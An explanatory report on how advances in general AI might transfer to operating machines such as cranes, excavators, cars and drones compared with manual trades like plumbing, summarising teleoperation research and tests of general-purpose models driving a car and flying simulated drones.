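# How gains in AI capability carry over to the operation of machines

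## Operators, machines and control inputs

People do some physical work by operating a machine that supplies the force, and some with their own bodies. A crane operator sits at a control station and moves levers, wheels or foot pedals. These controls extend the boom, turn the crane and raise the hook, while workers on the ground give directions by hand signal or radio, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Material Moving Machine Operators*. A plumber freeing a corroded pipe joint works by hand, holding the pipe with one wrench and turning the fitting with another. The plumber can't know beforehand how much force the joint will take, so they lean on the wrench, ease off, shift grip and perhaps heat the metal, while feeling for whether the thread is about to give or the pipe is about to twist.

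Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved rapidly at work whose inputs and outputs are information, such as text, code, mathematics and images. A crane needs only information from its operator, given through the levers, so a computer could in principle send the same signals. A plumber fitting a pipe joint also needs force and touch. It does not necessarily follow that better general AI will improve the operation of machines before it improves work like plumbing.

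### Machine-operated tasks and physical adaptation

In a *machine-operated task*, a machine does the physical work and the human contributes only control inputs. A *control input* is a command that sets what the machine does next, such as a joystick position, a steering angle, a speed or a waypoint (a position the machine should reach). *Physical adaptation* means continuously adjusting grip, force, posture or contact to objects whose properties the worker does not know in advance.

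These terms describe tasks, and most jobs include more than one kind. In O*NET, a US database of occupations, moving levers, pedals and dials has an importance score of 89 for *Excavating and Loading Machine and Dragline Operators, Surface Mining*, the same as setting up or inspecting the equipment beforehand. If an AI system took over the levers, someone would still have to inspect the excavator for faults such as a cracked hose. Plumbers also read blueprints and estimate costs, neither of which requires physical adaptation.

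Surveys of how physical a job is can fail to distinguish manual work from operating a machine. In O*NET's *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*, 86% of respondents reported using their hands almost continually to handle, control or feel objects, tools or controls, and a crane operator could give the same answer. The questions about posture separate the two jobs better. Of the plumbers, 64% work in cramped spaces and awkward positions at least once a week, and 60% spend more than half their time bending or twisting. Virginia Career VIEW's *Crane and Tower Operators* starts its list of abilities with control precision, which means setting a machine's controls quickly and repeatedly to exact positions, followed by coordination of several limbs, distance vision and depth perception. A computer wired to the crane would still need all of these abilities except limb coordination.

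Training times are also a poor guide. Crane operators may need several months of training and forklift drivers only a few days, while most plumbers serve a four- or five-year apprenticeship, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*. But apprentice plumbers spend part of that time studying building codes, mathematics and chemistry, and crane operators typically start with several years of experience in a related job.

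The boundary is also unclear where the machine meets the material. Digging with an excavator counts as machine-operated because the operator contributes only control inputs, and hydraulics replace muscle. But nobody has measured the resistance of the soil and buried stone, so the operator still has to infer it from the sound of the engine and the tilt of the cab, and adjust the controls to match.

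### The control loop

The operator of a machine observes the situation, decides what should happen, and issues a command. The machine responds, which changes the situation, and the cycle repeats.

Take a car entering a left-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres at 10 metres per second (36 km/h).

1. **Observe.** A camera frame shows the lane curving left, and a sensor gives the speed.
2. **Decide.** The driver, human or not, judges how tight the bend is, sees that the lane is clear and chooses to hold speed and follow the centre of the lane.
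3. **Command.** For a car of ordinary length, following that curve takes an angle of about 3 degrees at the front wheels, and the driver sends a steering command to match.
4. **The machine responds.** The wheels take a moment to turn, and the car begins to rotate. The next frame shows it a little to the right of centre, so the next command asks for slightly more steering.

*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four forms of driving command, which leave very different amounts of work to other software. The first is a series of waypoints. For a car taking a left-hand bend of 50 m radius at 10 m/s, these could be a point 9.9 m ahead and 1.0 m to the left for one second from now, and another 19.5 m ahead and 3.9 m to the left for two seconds from now. The second is a speed and a curvature (one divided by the radius), which for the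 same bend are 10 m/s and 0.02 per metre. The third sets the steering, throttle and brake directly. The fourth is words such as "turn left", which another program must turn into motion. A claim that an AI model "drives" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these outputs the model produced and which other systems processed it before it reached the wheels.

*Latency* is the time between an observation and when the command based on it takes effect. If a car reaches the bend at speed *v* and carries straight on for a latency *L*, it covers a distance *d* = *v* × *L* and ends up roughly *d*²/2*R* outside its intended path, where *R* is the radius of the bend. Doubling the latency therefore quadruples the error. With a latency of 0.3 seconds the error is 9 centimetres. At one second it is a metre, enough to put one side of the car over the line in a normal lane, and at two seconds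 it is nearly four metres. A driver who sees the bend coming can compensate by sending the command early, but can't do this when a child runs out from behind a van.

A system that responds slowly can sometimes operate a machine that moves slowly or can stop and wait. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which general-purpose models moved real robots, with the robot standing still during every query. A moving car keeps rolling while the model responds. In the paper's own test, general-purpose models drove a car around a parking lot at about walking pace, and under the quickest model the car typically rolled about 4 m between the camera frame and the command based on it.

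The loop also explains why two kinds of test can produce different results for the same system. An *open-loop test* uses recorded scenes, so the system's outputs do not affect what happens next. In a *closed-loop test*, each action changes the situation that the system must handle next. Suppose a model steers 2.5 degrees where the bend needs 3. In an open-loop test, the next frame still shows the car in its lane, because the recording follows the original driver's steering. In a closed-loop test, the car drifts outward, and the model must recover from a position that its training data may hardly cover. Open-loop scores can also understate a system's ability, since a sensible path that differs from the recorded one may count as an error. Ramabadran and colleagues note that researchers have mostly evaluated language models on driving with questions about recorded scenes, or with closed-loop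 driving in a simulator.

The *operating domain* of an automated system is the set of places, speeds, weather and traffic conditions for which its developers designed it or a regulator approved it. A regulator might approve a driverless taxi for one city's streets in dry weather but not in snow. A system can improve by making fewer errors in the same domain or by keeping the same error rate in a wider one. Comparisons between systems, or between a system and human drivers, are misleading if the results come from different domains.

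### What general AI could contribute

Cognitive AI capability here means four abilities: perception, reasoning, planning, and learning from instructions and examples. Perception means working out what is where from images and other signals. A crane operator uses all four abilities. The Department of Energy's *Crane and Tower Operator* specifies that an operator must see the load clearly and notice a worker who wanders into its path. The operator also works out whether the load will clear a wall, plans the order of the lifts so that one doesn't block the next, and learns the quirks of an unfamiliar crane after a few tries. The term does not cover fine control of force through touch, which plumbers depend on.

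Among general-purpose systems, *vision-language models* (VLMs) come closest to having these abilities in a form a machine could use. They take images and text and produce text. A typical VLM has an encoder that converts an image into numerical features, a component that aligns those features with the language model's representation of words, and a language model that generates text from both. Because it is trained on a vast range of images and text, it can describe a building site or answer questions about a road junction without any training specific to cranes or cars.

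A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a VLM trained further to output actions for a vehicle or robot. Hu and colleagues write the general form as *a* = *H*(*F*(*x*)). The input *x* combines camera images, instructions and the vehicle's own speed and steering, *F* is the VLM, and *H* is an added action head that converts the VLM's internal representation into an action. Some action heads output the action as text, while others calculate steering values or waypoints as numbers, choose among candidate paths, or refine a path step by step from random noise. Running a large model on every pass through the loop takes time, so some designers split the work between the VLM, which slowly produces guidance on what to do, and a faster conventional planner, which turns that guidance into a path the vehicle can physically follow.

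### Three routes from general AI to a machine

*Transfer* occurs when an improvement in general AI capability also improves performance in a machine-operated or physical task. It can happen in at least three ways.

Under *direct control*, a general-purpose model issues the commands itself, without training for that machine. The model receives camera frames and a description of the controls, and outputs a steering value and a speed. If a better model comes out, an engineer can connect it the same day without collecting driving data. But any weakness in the model, such as slow reactions, directly affects the driving.

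Developers can also build a *specialised system*, meaning one trained or engineered for a single kind of machine or task, using methods or pretrained weights from general AI. A borrowed method might be a network design that worked well on text. Pretrained weights are the numerical settings a model acquired from its general training, and developers can continue training from them on recordings of the machine at work. LINGO-2, from the driving company Wayve, is a vision-language-action model (VLA) trained on driving data and tested on public roads. This route takes longer than direct control because each new starting model requires another round of training and testing. The driving data may also limit the result more than the starting model does.

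Alternatively, a general model can write or improve the control software and take no part in running the machine. Robotics researchers have had language models write policy code, a program that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. For the bend above, a few lines of code could compute the steering angle from the curvature of the lane in a tiny fraction of a second, however long the model took to write them. Someone would still have to test whether the program works on a wet road.

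Talk2Drive is hard to classify because its language model affects how the car drives without controlling it directly. Ramabadran and colleagues cite Talk2Drive as an example of a language layer on top of conventional driving software. The model converts a passenger's spoken request into settings for that software, which does the driving.

Progress along the three routes can happen at different speeds, and the same advance can help on one and hurt on another. A model that reasons better because it thinks for longer is a better programmer but may be a worse driver, because the car keeps moving while it thinks. A general model's failure on a test course is therefore weak evidence about specialised systems. The success of a specialised fleet also does not by itself show that gains in general AI produced it, since cheaper sensors or another few million kilometres of recordings might have had the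 same effect.

### Moravec's observation

An observation the roboticist Hans Moravec made in 1988 gives reason to expect uneven results. He noted that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of "perception and mobility". He argued that evolution had refined seeing and moving for a billion years, and abstract thought for perhaps less than a hundred thousand.

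Others have since applied the idea, known as Moravec's paradox, to jobs. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) expected software engineering and the abstract parts of research to be automated sooner than work that relies heavily on perception and movement, such as plumbing, though he called this picture speculative. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox, and that it looks true mainly because researchers pay little attention to the many tasks that are easy for both people and computers, or hard for both. He also points out that computer vision was a standard example of something easy for people but hard for computers until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012 and 2013.

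That last objection matters most for the crane. Moravec considered both perception and mobility hard for machines, but perception has since become a good deal easier. Operating a crane takes plenty of perception, while the crane supplies the movement, so the paradox gives no clear prediction about the operator's job, even if it holds for the plumber's.

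## The argument that operating a machine is mostly a cognitive task

An argument with four premises, none of which depends on Moravec's paradox, suggests that AI will operate a crane long before it can free a corroded pipe.

1. The machine can already do the physical work.
2. The operator adds only perception, decisions and commands.
3. Gains in general AI improve all three.
4. They improve them fast enough, and reliably enough, for the machine to run unattended.

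If all four hold, tasks done by operating a machine should gain from better general AI sooner than tasks that need physical adaptation. The comparison also assumes, without saying so, that better general AI helps less with controlling grip and force than with steering and working levers. That is plausible if a plumbing robot would also need better hands, touch sensors and recordings of force, which a smarter language model wouldn't supply.

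A job is cognitive in a weak sense if everything the worker contributes passes through the controls as information, and in a strong sense if it draws mainly on abilities that general AI has been gaining, such as recognising objects, reasoning and planning. Playing a fast video game is cognitive in the weak sense, but much of a good player's skill is timing that the player couldn't put into words. Premise 3 depends on the strong sense, while evidence for premise 2 often supports only the weak one.

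### Supporters and critics

Frey and Osborne made an early version of the argument in *The Future of Employment* (2013). Until then, economists had grouped truck driving with legal writing and medical diagnosis as non-routine tasks that computers would struggle with. Frey and Osborne pointed to advances in fields such as machine learning and machine vision, and predicted that truck driving would "soon be automated" but that persuasion would not.

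The robotics company Physical Intelligence similarly describes planning a route through congested streets as "easy" for machines and picking up a chess piece as exceptionally difficult. But planning a route is only a small part of driving, and navigation software did it long before any car could steer itself through traffic.

Commercial use fits the predicted order better. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed autonomous robots task by task for the research organisation Epoch AI. They found that robots were already delivering food, moving goods around warehouses and inspecting remote infrastructure commercially, while most tasks that involve handling or assembling objects remained in the lab. The main exception was picking items in warehouses, where companies can design the surroundings around the robot. They add that the commercially deployed tasks are simpler and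 that purpose-built systems already do them well. The order may therefore be due more to years of specialised engineering than to gains in general AI.

Some critics reject the split between mind and body that premise 2 relies on. An essay published by Resilience argues that all work involves both to some degree, and that many tasks need near-instant coordination of fine movements. If this is true of operating an excavator, an operator's knowledge of soil would be partly physical habit, and nobody could extract it as a list of decisions for a computer with no experience of digging.

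Others dispute the order itself. One chapter of the Dwarkesh Podcast's interview with Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, is titled "Why robotics will scale faster than self-driving cars". One reason to expect this is that a robot folding laundry can drop a shirt and try again, whereas a car on a motorway can't. In AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan questions Moravec's paradox. He has also warned that the supposed difficulty of robotics offers "false comfort", since a breakthrough could come at any time.

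### What the machine can already do

Excavators and cranes can already do the physical work, so premise 1 depends mostly on whether a computer can send them commands and whether they follow those commands closely enough.

ASME's *Kit Turns Humble Machine into Smooth Excavator* describes how SRI International, a nonprofit research institute, made a diesel excavator remotely operable without altering its hydraulics. SRI's engineers bolted on computers, cameras and other sensors, and fitted electric motors that move the levers and pedals as a person would. Operators could control the excavator with wireless joysticks from about 100 yards away, or with a virtual-reality setup over the internet from about 20 miles away. Reuben Brewer, an engineer at SRI, said that adapting the kit to a bulldozer or forklift would take only a few months, mainly to scan the cab and work out where the motors should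 go.

In *High Precision Hydraulic Excavator Control for Heavy Duty Grading*, Werner, Eyschen and colleagues (2026) tested a new controller for grading (scraping the ground to a planned surface) on two excavators with different hydraulics. Its root-mean-square error, a typical deviation that gives extra weight to large ones, was 1.8 cm, compared with 4.7 cm for a commercial system. It also used the full hydraulic pressure available, whereas commercial systems stall too early. The steel and hydraulics were evidently capable of more precision than the commercial software achieved.

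Premise 1 is weaker for robots that have not yet proved useful in any workplace. In the online discussion *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?*, one participant described affordable robots as fragile, slow and expensive to maintain, and another argued that the real limit is return on investment, because people remain cheaper for many jobs. These objections apply less to an excavator, because its owner has already bought it to do the work and needs to justify only the cost of the sensors, motors and software.

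### The teleoperation test

*Teleoperation*, in which a person controls a machine from a distance and sees only what its sensors send, is a practical test of the first two premises. If a remote operator can do the job with only the sensor feed and the controls, the hardware is good enough, and an automated system lacks only the ability to control it. The operator's success shows that at least one way of turning the sensor feed into commands works, but not that anyone can program it or train a model to do it.

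Forklifts were being driven remotely on a commercial basis by 2021. Tech Brew (2021) reported that Phantom Auto sold software for driving vehicles remotely, and that most of the people driving with it were forklift operators. The company also sold a service in which a person gives a robot commands or draws its path as waypoints. This service is weaker evidence that operating a machine is mostly a cognitive task, because the robot handles much of the control itself. Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery, describes remote control at barge terminals, where one operator can switch between sites rather than wait for a crane to unload the bulk of the material. Caterpillar says the benefit there is safety and convenience rather than higher output.

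A failed test is harder to interpret because the controls may have caused the failure. In *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces* (2026), volunteers operating a robot arm did better with a virtual-reality controller when pushing buttons and with a 3D mouse when turning a knob. In *Comparing Alternate Modes of Teleoperation for Constrained Tasks*, Mower, Merkt and colleagues (2019) found that people performed better when they directed the motion the task required than when they directed each joint. A computer could send joint commands without a handheld device, so it might succeed where a person using awkward controls had failed.

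The test also leaves out several things that matter once the person has gone.

A remote operator may not hear the sounds or feel the tilt that an operator in the cab uses to judge how the digging is going. *Enhancing excavation performance and situational awareness in construction teleoperation using electro-tactile feedback* describes remote construction workers who rely too heavily on screens, have limited awareness of the site and have too much to take in. The study tried adding signals through the skin. In *Teleoperation Interfaces for Compact Demolition Robots*, Rodrigues, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot study with construction workers that compared a standard remote interface with one that gave operators more sensory information. If workers need this extra information to perform well, an automated system may need equivalent sensors, although it could read vibration or hydraulic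 pressure directly as numbers.

An operator in the cab can also climb down, look behind a spoil heap or ask a colleague where the gas main runs. A remote operator can phone someone on site, but that person is then doing part of the job, so a fair test would count their work too.

Delay on the link makes the test harder than the job itself. A radio signal covers SRI's 20 miles in a fraction of a millisecond, but cameras, video compression and network equipment add much more delay. One remedy is to send commands less often. *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* (2021) describes an interface through which 18 people operated a robot arm, partly by direct control and partly by scheduling short sequences of actions. A poor connection disrupts these sequences less than it disrupts direct control. A computer on board the machine would avoid the link, but a large model running on it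 would add its own delay.

The test leaves out legal responsibility. If a remote operator hits a gas main, investigators can still question the operator and the employer who assigned the work. If no person was operating the machine, its owner, the manufacturer and the software developer may each blame the others. An insurer or regulator may therefore refuse to allow unattended use, however well the machine digs.

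### How much of the skill is in the levers

Excavator operators take 5 to 10 years to become experts, according to earlier research cited in *Intuitive interaction flow* (2024). A computer could skip whatever part of that time goes into mastering the levers, so how much it would have to learn depends on how much of the time goes into judging soil and planning the dig.

The levers are awkward because each movement of a joystick drives only one part of the machine. Suppose an operator wants to drag the bucket towards the cab at a constant height. As the stick (the outer section of the arm) swings inward, its tip follows an arc, sinking until the stick hangs vertically and then rising. To compensate, the operator has to raise the boom (the inner section) as the tip sinks and lower it as the tip rises, at speeds that keep changing. A beginner has to think about these adjustments, which an expert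 makes without noticing.

Hermano Krebs and his group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a controller that removes the problem. According to MIT News' *MIT engineers design a better controller for operating construction diggers*, the operator grips and moves a miniature excavator arm and bucket, called the World-Space Interface, and a virtual excavator on six screens copies the motion. The group built 15 virtual environments, such as construction sites and mines, with tasks such as digging trenches and breaking rocks. Expert and novice volunteers used both the new controller and a joystick simulator for an hour a day over seven days, on tasks of increasing difficulty. The researchers compared their performance before and after the training.

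The novices improved with joysticks over the week but remained consistently worse than the experts. With the new controller, they matched the experts from the first session.

Experts did better in these simulated tasks largely because they were better at translating a desired bucket movement into joystick movements. A computer can do that translation with trigonometry, without any advance in general AI. So at least this part of the skill would be easier for a machine than we might expect from the years people spend learning to operate an excavator.

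The result is less informative about the rest of the job. Equal scores could mean that beginners had become as good as experts, or that experts had lost the benefit of their lever skills and were starting again. The tasks may also have been too easy with the new controller to reveal differences in judgement. MIT News doesn't report the number of volunteers or their scores, and Sumitomo Heavy Industries, a maker of industrial machinery, partly funded the research and took part in it. Nobody in the study dug real ground, and the controller had no force feedback, so experts couldn't use what they had learned about how soil feels through the machine.

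A reader who said he had been an operator for more than 20 years made this objection in a comment on New Atlas' *New controller makes operating an excavator almost instinctive*. He wrote that he could teach anyone to move the machine, but this didn't make them an operator. He said he had seen new operators cause millions of dollars of damage, and he stressed the ability to feel what the bucket is about to rip out of the ground, such as a fibre cable or water line. One comment is weak evidence, but the simulator didn't test the skills he described.

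Other experiments also suggest that the controls cause much of the difficulty. ERC Association's *Improved User Interface Controls Enabled for Excavators and Other Earthmoving Equipment* reports that, in short simulator tests, people moved 85% more soil with an earlier device that followed natural arm movements than with two joysticks, although the device tired their arms. In *SPOT* (2026), ten people operated a humanoid robot remotely through three interfaces. In all four tasks, the seven novices were faster on average with the SPOT interface than the three experienced users were with a first-person interface. In recovering from an unexpected drop, for example, the novices took 21.3 seconds and the experienced users 23.9. With SPOT, the experienced users took only 16.0 seconds. The better interface therefore narrowed the gap between the groups on that task but did not close it, and the size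 of the gap is uncertain because there were only three experienced users.

Much of the remaining work does look cognitive in the strong sense. Michael Salyers, a product manager at the machinery maker Komatsu, told Rock to Road that operators now also guide other machines and think about where material should go. *Interactive and Immersive Process-Level Digital Twin for Collaborative Human–Robot Construction Work* likewise assigns task planning and on-site improvisation to people, and precise repetitive motion to robots. Better general AI could plausibly supply these cognitive abilities, but perhaps not the ability to feel the difference between clay and a cable.

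### Four hard cases

When an excavator bucket hits an unexpected rock, the operator adapts physically through the controls, easing the lever and trying another angle. Ryan Luke Johns, chief executive of the automation company Gravis Robotics, told CONEXPO-CON/AGG, a construction trade show, that someone with 20 years on a machine knows when to release the stick before the machine slows, and that this moment changes with what is happening at the bucket. A model could not learn the timing for a particular machine from text alone, but it could learn from measurements. The push of a hydraulic cylinder is roughly the oil pressure times the area of the piston, so a 12 cm piston at 200 bar pushes with the weight of about 23 tonnes. A pressure sensor can track that force continuously. It would probably give little warning of a fibre cable, which an excavator can snap almost without resistance, so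 good maps and cautious operation matter more than force sensing near buried lines.

When a crane lifts a flat panel in the wind, the difficulty is motion rather than contact. The sideways force on the panel is about ½*ρCAv*², where *ρ* is the density of air, *C* a drag coefficient, *A* the panel's area and *v* the wind speed. For a 12 m² panel facing a 10 m/s wind, with *C* at 1.2, the force is roughly 860 newtons. If the panel weighs a tonne and hangs from 20 m of cable, it will settle about 1.8 m to one side, and a sudden gust could swing it almost twice as far. Each full swing takes about nine seconds. The operator can control the swing only by moving the point the panel hangs from, in time with the swing. The operator contributes only information, through the levers, and the swing is slow enough to leave time to calculate. The harder decision may be whether to lift at all, because a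 mistake could kill someone below.

A surgeon can guide an instrument through a blood vessel from a console. The robot supplies the movement, so the procedure is machine-operated, yet the instrument touches tissue almost continuously. *Manual, Joystick, or Haptic Control?* (2026) compared controllers for this task in a laboratory model of the vessels. The choice of controller affected how often the instrument prolapsed (buckled and slipped out of position). Experienced operators seemed to have fewer prolapses with every controller, and force feedback seemed to narrow the gap between novices and experts, but neither pattern was statistically significant. Four participants preferred the controller with force feedback, four preferred the same controller without it, and two preferred the joystick. So it remains unclear how much of the skill depends on touch. Surgery differs from digging in that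 a small error in force can injure the patient, and the operator may have no second attempt.

A robot arm accepts position commands, and if a person sends them, even folding a towel becomes a machine-operated task. This threatens the distinction between operating a machine and doing manual work. Companies already plan to use robots this way. The Robot Report suggests that 1X's home robot, NEO, should start out under the control of remote workers, long before it can act alone. A participant in *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* argued that remotely operated robots can already fold sheets and move boxes, so a cheap AI that controlled them as well as a person does would make them enormously profitable. If he is right, folding a towel also passes the teleoperation test, and the argument no longer explains why driving should come first.

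The reply is that a remote operator can do only some manual work. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes a person who took seven seconds to pick up and light a match. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she took four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles. Brooks also quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says that remote operators of robots lack force feedback at the wrists, fine control of the fingers and a sense of touch. Holson estimates their precision at 1 to 3 cm. An operator can handle towels despite these limits, because pinching and pulling are enough and the operator can see whether the grip holds, but can't handle a corroded pipe thread. The plumber's job therefore fails the test at present, and better AI alone wouldn't change that if the sensors can't detect what the fingers would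 have felt. How well models control robot arms is a separate question, which depends on their training as well as on the hardware. IEEE Spectrum warns that viewers often mistake a remotely operated robot for an autonomous one.

### A scale with several dimensions

A task is machine-operated if a machine supplies the force, and otherwise it is not. The robot arm shows that we can't use this distinction to predict what AI will learn first. The amount of physical adaptation still needed once a machine supplies the force varies along at least four dimensions.

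| Task | Contact with unfamiliar material | Information about force | Motions to command | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car | Tyres on the road | Seldom needed beyond tyre grip | Steering and speed | High at speed |
| Lifting with a crane | Mainly when attaching and landing the load | Cable tension and swing | Three or four | High near people |
| Digging with an excavator | Constant | Hydraulic pressure | Four for the arm, bucket and cab | Low in open ground, high near buried lines |
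| Guiding an instrument through a blood vessel | Almost constant | Resistance at the instrument, which the operator may not feel | Few for each instrument | Very high |
| Folding a towel with a robot | Constant, but forgiving | Mostly visible | Six or seven per arm, plus the grippers | Low |
| Freeing a corroded pipe joint by hand | Constant | Touch and muscle tension | Many joints of the hands, arms and body | A leak or a broken pipe |

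Each motion a machine can make adds combinations that the operator, whether a person or a model, must learn to coordinate. Mussa-Ivaldi, Argall and their colleagues (2023) had people steer a robot arm through sensors worn on the upper body, and only some had learned to do it after five sessions. A model still needs examples or practice that cover the combinations, even though it doesn't have a person's trouble with unfamiliar controls.

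Tasks can rank differently on each dimension. Driving needs few commands and little information about force, but an error at speed can be fatal. Towel folding needs many more commands and constant contact, but a failed fold wastes only a few seconds. If contact and coordination hold AI back, it should master driving first, as the four premises suggest. If the harm from rare errors holds it back, it could master towel folding first, even though folding requires far more physical adaptation from a robot.

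## What happens when general-purpose models are given the controls

The most direct way to test premise 3, that gains in general AI improve perception, decisions and commands, is to give a general-purpose model direct control of a machine and see how well it does. By late 2026 researchers had tried this with a car and drones, and NASA had driven a Mars rover along routes that a general-purpose model planned.

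### A car on a cone course

For their parking-lot test, Ramabadran and colleagues fitted a 2022 Toyota Corolla with a comma four, a camera-equipped computer that mounts on the windscreen and can steer, accelerate and brake the car. The AI model had three tools. One returned camera images along with the car's speed and steering angle. Another set the car moving with a chosen direction, steering amount (0 to 100%), speed (0.5 to 3.5 metres per second) and duration (5 to 60 seconds). The third stopped the car. A new command replaced the one that was running, and the car braked when a command ran out. Until then it kept moving, even if the model had not yet chosen its next command.

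Cones marked a 127 m course that ran up one aisle of the lot, across, and down another, with one left turn and two right turns, and finished in a box of blue cones. Each model had up to three attempts within one continuous conversation, so it could draw on earlier ones. After each failure the researchers asked it to reflect on what had gone wrong. A person sat in the driver's seat with a foot over the brake and ended the attempt if the car left the course or was about to hit something. The score was the furthest point the car reached along the course while staying within 4 m of the centre line.

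| Model | Developer | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Typical delay before a motion command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 49% | 100% | not needed | 4.9 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 s |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 s |

The delays are medians, measured from the model's previous use of a tool. Astra's successful run took 24 commands, and the car reached the blue cones 4 minutes and 44 seconds after the first command. The car stood still for about a third of the run. Grok and Sol never got past the first turn.

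The best evidence for transfer here is the difference between OpenAI's two models, Astra and the older Sol. Both ran in the same *harness* (the software that connects a model to its task), with the same prompts and nearly the same delay, yet Astra finished the course and Sol covered 6% of it in each of three attempts. The researchers think it likely that neither model had much training on driving, though only OpenAI could confirm that. If they are right, the newer general model drove far better than its predecessor without much training on driving.

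### Why ten attempts failed

The most common mistake was misreading the cones that marked the lane's boundary, which was a factor in 8 of the 11 attempts, including every one by Grok and Sol. The first line of cones ran diagonally across the view, and the model had to work out which side of it the lane was on. Sol wrongly assumed that a cone's colour showed whether it marked the left or right edge.

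The attempts that got furthest before failing ended because the model committed to a plan too early. On its first attempt, Astra judged that the car was lined up, straightened the wheel and commanded 1.5 m/s just before a right turn. Its last command, full steering to the right, was correct but came too late. Fable's third attempt ended at the same turn. Fable commanded only 30% steering to the right, though even at full steering the car typically had a turning radius of about 16 m.

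Old images made these mistakes worse. Fable sent that gentle turn 20 seconds after its last image of the road. On Grok's second attempt, the final command relied on an image 17 seconds old, and the car had rolled 7.4 m since it was taken. Letting a command run out was safer but slower, because this car's steering motor turns the wheel only once the car is rolling. From a standstill, the wheel took about 4 seconds to reach most of the requested angle, compared with 1.9 seconds on the move. Fable lost more time this way than any other model, and during its second attempt the car was moving only 15% of the time.

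However, delay doesn't explain the ranking. Sol was nearly as quick as Astra but came last, while Fable was by far the slowest and came second. On this course, speed made little difference unless a model read the cones correctly.

### Correct diagnosis, unchanged driving

The models mostly diagnosed their failures correctly, but only two drove much better afterwards. After its first attempt, Astra proposed shorter moves at 0.5 to 0.8 m/s near bends. On its second, it kept to those speeds throughout and looked at the road 33 times instead of 13. Fable noted after its second attempt that it had mistaken the left edge of the lane for the right edge, and on its third it got past the first turn.

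Grok's reflection was just as sensible. It planned to send each new command while the previous one still had several seconds left, and wrote "short overlapping moves" at the start of its third attempt, but then let every command run out before sending the next. Grok could have avoided this by setting longer durations, without thinking any faster. Sol described the cone colours as irrelevant, sent two commands to drive straight ahead, and finished in the same place as before.

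Ramabadran and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing, which other researchers had already found in games. The gap matters for premise 3 because many tests of general AI score the quality of an explanation, and a model could do better on them without steering any better.

The test setup was partly to blame. On its third attempt, Sol requested 1 m/s but the car reached 2.8 m/s, because the car's control software overshoots when starting from rest. The prompt also told every model that a 90-degree turn at full steering and 1 m/s takes about 60 seconds, but the turning radius measured during the test implies about 25 seconds. Fable noticed that the car was turning more sharply than it expected and cut its default steering to 30%, which proved too gentle on its next attempt.

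### How much weight one success can carry

Each model had only one independent trial, because its later attempts built on the earlier ones. If the researchers repeated the whole exercise, Astra might fail and Grok might finish. All the attempts used the same course, so some of the improvement may come from knowing the layout rather than learning to handle the car. A driver on an unfamiliar road gets only one attempt, and no model completed half the course on its first.

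The scores are also sensitive to the rules. Astra swung as much as 5.4 m from the centre line on its first attempt before recovering. With a limit of 3 m rather than 4 m, that attempt would have scored 17% instead of 49%.

Nobody measured how long a person takes. The researchers expect well under a minute, which is plausible for someone driving normally, and 127 m takes 36 seconds at the highest speed the tools allowed. A more useful comparison would be a teleoperation test in which a person saw only the same still images and had only the same three tools. If people also struggled, the interface would be part of the problem.

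The interface had already needed a lot of work. In early versions, the model drew a path for the car to follow, and the software rejected paths that the car couldn't manage. During one development run, the car rolled 2.4 m while the model was planning, and the software rejected a valid turn because the car was no longer where the path began. Models were also poor at judging distances in metres, so the researchers switched to steering percentages. Whether a model agreed to drive at all also depended on how the researchers presented the task. A score of 6% therefore applies to a model with a particular harness, and a better harness might raise it.

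Cost is a further obstacle. The successful run used $7.74 of computing at list prices, according to Ramabadran and colleagues, or about $57 per kilometre. Ramabadran told The Register that models built for driving will remain the practical choice for the foreseeable future because they are faster, cheaper and have far more experience of real roads. The Israeli news site Srugim relayed his remarks in *נתנו למודלי AI שונים לנהוג ברכב אמיתי*.

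### Ten models flying drones

Drones in a simulator allow far more repetition. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, tested ten models on a benchmark they call DroneCATS. At each step the model receives the image from the drone's forward camera, an instruction such as "go to the white car", and a list of its last five actions. It then chooses one of four actions:

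- **Go** towards a point in the image, for a distance the model chooses.
- **Rotate** on the spot to look around.
- **Think** while the drone holds its position.
- **Finished**, which declares that the drone has arrived.

Ordinary flight software carries out the model's actions. The tasks differ in whether the target is in view at the start and whether it moves, which gives four types: approach, search, track, and search and track. The model succeeds only if it declares arrival while the target is in view and the drone is close to it, usually within 5 m. Each model flew 80 simulated tasks twice, for a total of 160 runs.

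| Model | Approach | Search | Track | Search and track | Overall success | Came within range | Delay per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.5% | 67.5% | 55% | 47.5% | 64.4% | 72.5% | 3.5 s |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 62.5% | 47.5% | 70% | 50% | 57.5% | 65% | 2.0 s |
| GPT-5 | 55% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 65% | 55% | 71.2% | 1.4 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.5% | 47.5% | 40% | 40% | 46.2% | 51.2% | 2.9 s |
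| Qwen3.5-27B | 60% | 45% | 25% | 27.5% | 39.4% | 40.6% | 1.0 s |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, fine-tuned | 35% | 35% | 27.5% | 27.5% | 31.2% | 32.5% | 0.6 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.5% | 15% | 32.5% | 5% | 21.2% | 63.1% | 1.4 s |
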